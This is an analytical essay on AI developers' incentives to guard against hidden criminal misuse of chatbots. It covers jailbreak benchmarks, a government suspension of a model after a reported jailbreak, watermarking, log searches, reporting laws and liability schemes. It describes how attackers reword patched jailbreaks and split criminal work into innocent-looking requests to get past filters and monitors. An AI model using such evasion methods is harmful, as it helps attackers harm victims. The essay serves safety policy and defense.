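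A screenshot of a bomb recipe looks damning, while advice on avoiding detection looks much like ordinary privacy advice. The pattern is therefore consistent with safeguards that cover whatever would look worst in public, but also with a reasonable wish not to refuse journalists and dissidents who need privacy. The benchmark's average slightly understates how well developers' safeguards work, because somebody had deliberately removed them from two of the 27 models, but it overstates how well the models resist determined attackers, who ask more than one question.

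Public safety tests have the same bias. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, argue that these tests concentrate on overt attacks and low-stakes tasks. Weak open-weight models can already do most of these tasks, so an attacker would gain little by using a leading model. Brown and colleagues add that developers often need safety testing to satisfy legal and reputational concerns. A test of blatant requests serves those purposes well because anyone can understand a refusal, but it provides little evidence of whether safeguards would stop an extortionist whose requests look ordinary.

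Cisco (2026) makes a related complaint that three widely used tests understate what a persistent attacker can do because they consist of single questions. It found that a model's resistance to single messages poorly predicted its resistance over a whole conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, the attack success rates for single messages and whole conversations differed by 55 percentage points.

Newer tests have only partly corrected this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. One of its five components tests whether models still refuse when users try common jailbreaking techniques. The index deliberately covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves more sophisticated attacks for later versions. Artificial Analysis wants the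 index to help customers choose a model, so for now it would steer them toward the developer whose models most reliably refuse obviously bad requests.

Developers' private tests may be much better than the public ones. But a company that designed its safeguards around the public tests would do well on visible requests and learn little about hidden misuse. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this danger when only some tasks are measured.

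### Protection before any traced attack

The strongest evidence against the conclusion is that some developers have worked hard to prevent misuse that nobody had traced to them. Anthropic introduced a dedicated set of filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results of both companies' 2026 models to more than a year of work on such layered safeguards.

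Anthropic went further when its models became unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use it to secure software. In June it released a version of a later Mythos model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 would pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore gave up any revenue from public sales of its most capable model for about two months, then sold the public a Mythos model with some of its most valuable abilities blocked.

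Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the other burdens. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It also knew that the filters' wide safety margin would frustrate honest users, and many complained.

Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this had "real costs for us with customers". Of all these measures, this one is the hardest to explain as a response to visible failures, because keeping records helps investigators find someone who spreads an attack over several weeks but doesn't prevent an embarrassing screenshot.

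Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which markets itself as safe and so benefits from describing its sacrifices. But the leaderboard independently supports the main claim. In FAR.AI's tests, Claude Fable 5's filters blocked every plain harmful request in all five domains.

For 11 months, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' platforms, a large gap that outsiders couldn't see. The gap was an oversight, not a budget decision, but a similar one in the public product would probably not have lasted that long, because outsiders try to break its safeguards every day.

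### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government was responding to an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found and reported a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

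The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government lifted it on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. The other models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. Anthropic said the behaviour lay inside the safety margin and was unlikely to be dangerous. It had an interest in saying so, but anyone with access to those models could check the comparison.

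The case shows that a developer can suffer serious consequences even when no one has traced a crime to its model. Anthropic lost its best product for more than two weeks, although there was no known victim. Premise 3 therefore needs an exception for governments that act on the possibility of harm.

But the penalty depended more on visibility than on seriousness. The government acted because officials had seen a report about one model, while other models with the same ability stayed on sale. Anthropic then trained a new filter for the behaviour in the report, which it says blocks that jailbreak more than 99% of the time. The filter also wrongly flags more requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, it used engineers' time and inconvenienced customers to fix a visible failure that hardly mattered. The argument predicts this bias towards visible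 failures, although here the failure embarrassed the company before government officials rather than on social media.

The affair also prompted Anthropic to propose scoring jailbreaks separately on how much capability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A viral jailbreak that only produced information from an ordinary textbook would score high for being easy to find but low for capability. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November. A company that assigned its engineers by such scores would pay less attention to viral jailbreaks that give attackers little capability.

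### Why developers guard against hidden dangers

Developers may protect against biological misuse because they fear a single disaster that investigators would trace to them. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion thinks that, without safeguards, its AI has a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a biological disaster. It thinks investigators would have a 50% chance of tracing the disaster to the company, which would then be destroyed. Its expected loss is $50 million a year, so under the spending model it would spend $3.9 million (ln(50), in millions) on preventing the disaster. In the same model, it spent $2.2 million on preventing visible failures and only $1.4 million on preventing serious misuse such as extortion.

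A purely selfish company could spend most on a harm that has never happened. This explanation fits the results for biology at all four companies, including those with weak safeguards elsewhere. It is consistent with premise 5 but limits the conclusion mainly to smaller crimes that nobody expects to trace.

Government pressure explains the cyber safeguards better than the biological ones. The order against Fable 5 came a year after Anthropic's first weapons filters, so it can't have caused them. But milder pressure began before the order. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government for nearly two years on testing models before release. It was also discussing a planned executive order on AI with officials during the weeks when it doubled its safeguards staff. A company in that position might strengthen its safeguards to avoid being told to do so.

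Fear of liability would lead developers to protect against harms that might end in court. Most lawsuits so far concern suicide and other harm to chatbot users, so they don't explain biology filters. Fear of lawsuits after a catastrophe might explain them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their most advanced models. It retreated after a public backlash, while Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. OpenAI is unlikely to have supported the bill if it thought such liability was negligible. Again, the motive applies to disasters and not to ordinary extortion.

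The remaining explanation is that some people at these companies want to prevent harm whether or not that harm would hurt the company. Outsiders can't observe this motive directly. The best evidence for it is that companies exposed to the same disasters, governments and courts have behaved so differently. Google is worth trillions and has at least as much to lose as Anthropic, but in July Anthropic's cyber safeguards cost at least 24 times as much to break as Google's. Anthropic also relies more on its reputation for safety to sell its products and had more time to improve its filters, which may also explain the difference.

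Ordinary crime could help to separate these motives. If an extortionist takes $50,000 from a dentist and nobody will trace the crime to a developer's model, concern for victims gives the developer a reason to stop the extortionist, but fear of disaster, government pressure and fear of liability give it little. Anthropic and OpenAI blocked most of FAR.AI's cyber requests, which included requests to steal passwords and data, but those requests were plainly criminal. Nobody has published a comparable test of whether developers catch criminals whose individual requests look innocent.

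### Differences between developers

The conclusion fits some companies much better than others, and it fits Anthropic poorly, at least for weapons and hacking. OpenAI filtered biological and cyber requests heavily but hardly filtered the other three domains. Its model still resisted jailbreaks in those three, presumably because OpenAI had trained it well to refuse.

Google comes closer to the predicted pattern. Outside biology, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost all plain requests but was easily jailbroken. Google also excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside its product and found a thumbs-down button and a legal form, neither of which let them describe a jailbreak properly. These tools suit a user reporting an offensive answer much better than a researcher reporting a dangerous weakness.

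xAI provides the clearest contrast between a visible failure and a hidden one. When Grok praised Hitler in public in July 2025, the company removed the faulty code after 16 hours. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed its safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that Grok had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated one. xAI may have acted on the email without replying, but nine months later FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons cost $102 to find on Grok 4.5.

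xAI was hardly diligent about visible failures either, since it took two weeks to stop Grok from undressing people in public. Its record suggests a company that spent little on safeguards of any kind and reacted quickly to some embarrassments. It may have improved since. A later ranking, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 third for security, ahead of several Claude and GPT models.

DeepSeek didn't fix a failure that was already public. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A jailbreak published for the previous model still worked unchanged. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so it may see little point in safeguards that users can remove. But open weights alone don't explain weak safeguards, since the two safest model families in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark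 were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight family from Abu Dhabi.

### Fixes that stop jokers and attackers

A company that cares only about visible failures may still protect the public if its fixes also work against skilled attackers. But blocking the wording of a viral jailbreak does little to stop them. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI rarely used published jailbreaks word for word, because they expected companies to have patched the exact text of widely circulated ones. They instead rebuilt the underlying techniques in new wording, which was enough to break Gemini and Grok hundreds of times because the patches had left most of the weakness in place.

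Filters can do much more if they cover a subject instead of a phrase. They make jailbreaks on that subject harder, although they won't stop a chatbot from swearing. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that examine whole conversations and uploaded images as well as single messages, along with monitors that check a model's hidden reasoning. An attacker then has to get past several checks. If each of three checks missed 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes were unrelated, only one harmful request in 1,000 would get through. A good jailbreak may fool several checks at once, so the true figure would be higher. Timm and colleagues also recommend training models to put a developer's instructions above a user's, which would have helped protect the Chevrolet dealer from fraud as well as pranks.

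Public jailbreaks can help developers build these broader fixes. Timm and colleagues suggest turning each newly discovered jailbreak into a template, generating many variations and testing future models against them. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If so, a viral screenshot could lead to a fix that also stops an extortionist, provided the engineers do more than block the wording in the screenshot.

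## Ways to make hidden misuse count

A developer avoids the consequences of hidden misuse because nobody traces the crime to its model and nobody holds it responsible for untraced crimes. Reforms could address either problem. Log searches, watermarks, shared data and reporting laws could raise the share of crimes traced to a model, so that developers face consequences for more of the harm. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks, tests before release and liability divided by market share could push a developer to improve its safeguards even if nobody ever linked its model to a crime.

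### Searching provider logs for victims

A firm that receives a ransom note could send it to the large developers and ask them to search their logs to see whether their models wrote it, though victims have no general right to such a search. A match would show that the attacker used AI and identify the model, the second and third links in the chain. In the worked example, people noticed 700 of 1,000 harms but identified the model in only 84. If log searches identified the model in 60% of the 700, that number would rise to 420. If investigators could show a failed safeguard in half of those cases, as before, the traced share of all harms would rise from 4.2% to 21%. Half may be too low, because the logs also contain the attacker's requests.

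Such searches seem feasible for prose. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested one in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (2023). They stored 15 million passages written by a language model, used software to reword some, and then looked for the stored passage closest in meaning. The search detected 80 to 97% of the reworded passages and wrongly matched 1% of passages written by people. A large developer has far more answers to search, so it would need a much lower rate of false matches before anyone relied on a match in court.

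If the extortionist used the chatbot only to read stolen files and decide how much to demand, her victim would have no AI text to submit. Records also expire. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so if a firm discovered a theft in October, any record of someone using Fable 5 to plan it in July would be gone. Keeping text for a year takes little storage, but it exposes honest customers' conversations to thieves, courts and curious employees for longer.

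### Watermarks and other traces

A developer can make its model's writing easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues describe a simple version. Before the model picks each word, software uses the previous word and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and then makes green words slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can count the green words in a suspicious text and calculate a score:

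z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green words, T is the total number of words, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose γ is a half and a 200-word ransom note contains 140 green words. Ordinary writing would have about 100, so z is 40 / √50, or about 5.7. Ordinary writing would score that high by chance less than once in 100 million notes.

Google tested a related method, watermarking, on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

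Watermarks work less well for computer code, where often only one or two words can come next. An attacker can also have another model rewrite the text, and anyone running an open-weight model can switch the watermark off. Developers also have little commercial incentive to use watermarks, since the first to watermark everything would make its model easier to blame than its competitors'. A legal duty on all developers would remove that disadvantage. The EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated text so that software can recognise it as artificial, but the mark doesn't have to identify the model.

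*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* recommends that funders such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, support better ways to recognise AI use from logs and leftover files. It also suggests honeypots, decoy systems that attract AI agents and record how they behave. Honeypots would mainly help investigators recognise AI use. To identify which model was used, investigators would also need samples of how each developer's agents behave, and those samples would go out of date with every release.

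### Pooling what different companies know

When an attacker uses several companies' models, each developer has only part of the record. The victim's security firm may have the finished scripts, and a cloud company may know who rented the server. The same essay proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange to combine this data in the public interest. It would be modeled on the Global Signal Exchange, through which companies share data on online scams.

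Parts of this already exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an agreement, brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about weaknesses in their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to reveal how much they use it. A 2015 law also lets American companies share technical signs of an attack and shields them from some lawsuits for doing so. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would extend that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

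A private data pool could stop an attacker without any developer losing a customer, because outsiders would never learn whose model the attacker used. Companies may also contribute little if most of what they know reflects badly on their own products. Government membership would help with the first problem. In the essay's example, pooled data show that one model greatly helped many attackers, which could lead officials to require stronger safeguards or tighter access.

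### What developers must report

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to report some incidents, or soon will. The table compares three of these laws.

| Law | Misuse the developer must report | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Misuse that causes a catastrophe, or theft of a model that leads to death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials; the public gets no right to see it |
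| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials; the public gets no right to see it |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents to which a model with "systemic risk" contributed, directly or indirectly | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; no duty to publish |

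California defines a catastrophe narrowly. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

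The extortionist's crimes fall outside this definition both because her victims lose far less than $1 billion and because she directs the model herself. Anthropic would not have had to report the data-theft campaign against 17 organisations either. The law might not cover even a ransomware attack that did $2 billion of damage, if the attacker used a model to write the ransomware but supervised the attack herself.

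New York uses the same definition. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, adds that the 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Fines are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California exempts them too. Both states will produce yearly summaries for the governor and legislators, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but these will combine the incidents and leave out names.

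The Hugging Face intrusion showed how little these definitions cover. A California official told legislators in August 2026 that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Illinois has adopted the same definition, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their own developers, not customers who commit crimes. Even when an incident must be reported, the report needs little more than a date and a short description. After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that the state needed to ensure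 it received enough information about serious incidents.

European law covers much more. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to someone's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. If an extortionist shut down a hospital and a patient nearly died, the developer would probably have to report the incident once it knew its model had contributed. BCLP, a law firm, gives a deadline of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear whether $1 million taken from an engineering firm counts as serious damage to property.

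The voluntary code also asks for evidence that could link an incident to a model. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories' reports must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents in the news, research and incident databases, and give outsiders a way to report them. A developer that never searches its own logs could therefore still have to follow up a hospital's complaint. Under SB 53, by contrast, the reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, which benefits companies that avoid looking for incidents.

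European regulators have been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model, require changes and, in serious cases, ask a company to withdraw the model. Wilson Sonsini also reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small.

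These laws do little to help customers or investors compare developers. A confidential report raises the traced share, because an official learns which model the attacker used, but it doesn't narrow the attribution gap, because the public still doesn't know. Any pressure therefore has to come from officials, and in America even that could weaken. GovTech reports that the House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, and that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws, though it would give companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

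### What happened when food became traceable

Food producers used to have much the same protection as AI developers. Someone with *Salmonella* poisoning has usually eaten dozens of foods that week, from companies with their own suppliers, and can rarely tell which food was contaminated.

Pouliot and Sumner (2008) model this problem in *Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality*. Farms sell to marketers, marketers sell to consumers, and either can make the food unsafe. A farm pays for its mistake only if someone traces the food back through both steps. In simplified form:

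farm's expected cost = P(farm makes the food unsafe) × P(consumer identifies marketer) × P(marketer identifies farm) × damages

If consumers identify the marketer half the time and marketers identify the farm half the time, the farm pays for a quarter of the harm it causes. If marketers learn to identify the farm every time, it pays for half, and that share won't rise until consumers get better at identifying the marketer. Pouliot and Sumner find that food becomes less safe as the number of farms and marketers grows, and that better tracing leads both to supply safer food. They also find that poor tracing at the consumer's end weakens the farm's incentive. For AI, this implies that perfect watermarks would achieve little if most victims never noticed or reported the crime.

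In 1996, public laboratories in the United States started PulseNet, a network that traces food poisoning much more effectively than before. The laboratories compare the DNA of bacteria from patients in different states, so a few scattered illnesses with the same source stand out. In *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet*, Scharff and colleagues (2016) compared reported illnesses with states' use of the network between 1994 and 2009. They estimated that PulseNet prevented about 276,000 illnesses a year by giving companies a reason to handle food more safely, and about 20,000 more by speeding up recalls. The network cost public agencies $7.3 million a year and saved more than $500 million in medical costs and lost work.

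If that is right, the effect on companies' behaviour was about 14 times as large as the effect of removing bad food from shops. But the researchers inferred the behaviour from illness figures and didn't observe it in factories. The government also introduced stricter rules for meat plants in the same period, which may explain some of the improvement. Most of the prevented illnesses are also extrapolated, since only about one in 29 *Salmonella* cases is officially counted.

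A later change gives better evidence about tracing itself. In September 2013, American laboratories began sequencing the whole genome of every *Listeria* sample they received from a patient. Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation of Nationwide Real-time Whole-genome Sequencing to Enhance Listeriosis Outbreak Detection and Investigation*, reported that investigators traced one outbreak to a food in the year before the change, four in the first year after it and nine in the second. The number of patients linked to a food rose from six to 93.

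In 2015 investigators used genetic matching to connect the ice-cream company Blue Bell to ten illnesses, three of them fatal and some dating back to 2010. They could do this because laboratories had kept records of the old infections, even though no one knew their source at the time. Blue Bell recalled all its products, later pleaded guilty to selling contaminated food, and agreed to pay $19.35 million. An AI developer that deletes its logs after 30 days can't trace old misuse in this way.

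The food studies support the claim that companies respond when tracing improves. But *Listeria* doesn't try to avoid identification and can't move to another factory to escape inspectors, so the studies provide little evidence about whether tracing would keep improving against an extortionist who knew how it worked.

### Paying for private jailbreak reports

Paying people who find jailbreaks can make a weak safeguard expensive for its developer before anyone commits a crime. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past its biological safeguards. FAR.AI's tester found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If xAI had paid $25,000 for each, it would have owed about $9.6 million, though a real programme would pay only once for closely related methods. Such bills would give developers a reason to strengthen their safeguards whether or not premise 2 holds or a screenshot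 goes viral.

Few AI vendors invite outsiders to report jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors' policies on how outsiders can report security flaws. It found that 36% of vendors had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. By contrast, model extraction, which means copying a model by questioning it, was eligible for reporting in nine out of ten mentions.

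Those numbers are small, but they fit the argument well, because extraction steals from the vendor while a jailbreak mostly endangers other people. Vendors gave different reasons. Google's policy, for example, stated that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and may be impossible to fix completely. The first reason makes sense if security means protecting one user's data from another, but much less sense if the user is planning to steal from a hospital.

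Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. Researchers could publish after the companies had time to fix the problem. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long each fix took. Customers could then compare developers without waiting for a crime. Ordinary software has had such a coordinator since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends that coordinator reports about AI systems.

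Developers would have to cooperate, and they may not want to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits leads some to ignore reports, since a record of a known weakness could help a plaintiff. If a clearinghouse kept a time-stamped copy of each report, developers would find it harder to claim they didn't know. But it would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal. Even a generous programme would do little about an extortionist who doesn't need a jailbreak because each of her requests looks ordinary.

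### Testing safeguards before release

A government that can delay a model's release can penalize a developer for weak safeguards immediately, without needing a victim or an investigation. The EU comes closest to this. According to ALLAI, companies that follow the EU's code must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before selling it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for the models.

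A regulator could base a minimum standard on the kind of result FAR.AI publishes, for example by requiring that a universal jailbreak in any weapons domain cost at least $10,000 to find. But developers might train their models to pass the test, and the test might miss hidden misuse, as today's public tests do.

Regulators could estimate how much misuse goes undetected by hiring people to pose as criminals. Suppose testers ran 100 imitation extortion campaigns against invented companies, splitting the work into ordinary-looking requests, and the developer caught 30. The detection rate would be about 30%, give or take nine percentage points. If the developer had caught 60 real campaigns in the same period, the total would be roughly 200.

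Dividing the number of misuse cases a developer reports by the share of testers it catches would help a court or regulator estimate the untraced harm, which they need to set a fair damages multiplier. It would also protect a developer that looked hard for misuse. A company that reported 60 cases and caught 30% of the testers would have an estimated total of about 200, compared with about 250 for one that reported five and caught 2%. The method would underestimate the total if real criminals were better at hiding than the testers, as the most dangerous ones probably are.

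Open-weight models need a different test because users can remove the safeguards after downloading them. The tester would have to measure what the model can do without safeguards. If the results are alarming, the only effective step is to stop the release, which also keeps the model from honest users.

### Dividing liability by market share

American courts once faced many victims who couldn't identify the company that had harmed them. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she couldn't tell which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it couldn't have made those pills.

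The rule makes sense because the companies all used the same formula. If every pill is equally dangerous, a company that sold 10% of them caused about 10% of the harm, and over many lawsuits it pays for roughly that share.

AI models are not equally dangerous. Suppose two developers each have half the market. Criminals do $20 million of harm with the first developer's model, which has strong safeguards, and $180 million with the second's. Under the market-share rule in *Sindell*, each developer would pay $100 million. That is five times the harm the first developer's model helped cause, but only a little more than half the harm the second's did. FAR.AI's results suggest that such differences are realistic, since Claude's cyber safeguards cost at least 24 times as much to break as Gemini's. New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for gun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001)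 partly because guns, unlike DES pills, are not identical.

The rule would be unfair, but it could still improve safeguards. If the careful developer prevented another $10 million of harm, its bill would fall by $5 million. Driving criminals to a competitor wouldn't lower a developer's bill, because total harm would stay the same. Victims would still have to show that the attacker used AI, which they did for 21% of harms in the worked example. A developer with a quarter of the market would therefore bear 0.21 × 0.25, or about 5%, of any change in the harm done with its model. In the spending model, it would spend $4.0 million on preventing serious misuse instead of $1.4 million.

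That calculation assumes that courts make developers pay without proof that a safeguard failed, since nobody can prove that without knowing which model was used. It also leaves out companies that give their models away, whose share of sales may be close to zero even if many criminals use their models.

A legislature could reduce the unfairness by adjusting market shares for safety test results. If the careless developer's model helped with nine times as many harmful requests in the tests as the careful developer's, the careless developer would pay $180 million of the $200 million and the careful one $20 million. But with so much money depending on the tests, every developer would have a strong reason to train its models for them and to dispute the results.

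### Privacy, open-weight models and silence

More tracing means companies keep more of what people tell their chatbots, including medical worries and business plans. In 2025, a court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the company objected that this violated users' privacy. Searches can also flag innocent people. If a ransom note wrongly matched one account in a million, a search of 500 million accounts would produce 500 false suspects.

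Developers could reduce this risk by storing coded fingerprints of their models' answers instead of the conversations. The developer would fingerprint a victim's ransom note in the same way, compare it with the stored fingerprints, and ask a court for permission before identifying the customer. It would need several separate matches to rule out coincidence. Fingerprints help less with the fourth link, because a fingerprint of an answer doesn't show what the customer asked. Keeping conversations longer for accounts that monitoring has already flagged would preserve some of that evidence without keeping everyone's conversations.

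Some attackers would certainly respond to tracing by moving to open-weight models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes that they can make up for a weaker model by running it for longer or building better software around it. Yet the groups whose servers CrowdStrike found relied mostly on Claude even though DeepSeek's models were freely available, so hosted models must offer attackers something worth the risk. If tracing drives them to worse tools, some attacks will fail or take longer. This argument gets weaker as open-weight models improve, and it would no longer hold if they matched hosted ones.

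The hardest objection to answer is that developers now publish threat reports voluntarily, and if those reports led to fines and lawsuits, a company could avoid both by finding less misuse. New York's fines for failing to report wouldn't change this much. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and outsiders had a 10% chance of discovering an omission. Even a $3 million fine would then add only $300,000, on average, to the cost of staying silent.

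American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for AI, with laws that let companies combine and anonymise reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. The European Commission has also made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this principle will hold in practice.

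Anonymity keeps developers willing to report misuse, but it also spares them the market pressure that tracing was supposed to create. A law could instead name the developer and charge it less for misuse that it finds and reports itself. If a developer paid only the actual damage in cases it reported, and 24 times the damage in cases that outsiders uncovered, it would have good reason to search its logs first. But it would still pay for each case it found, so a developer that expected outsiders to find almost nothing might prefer not to search.
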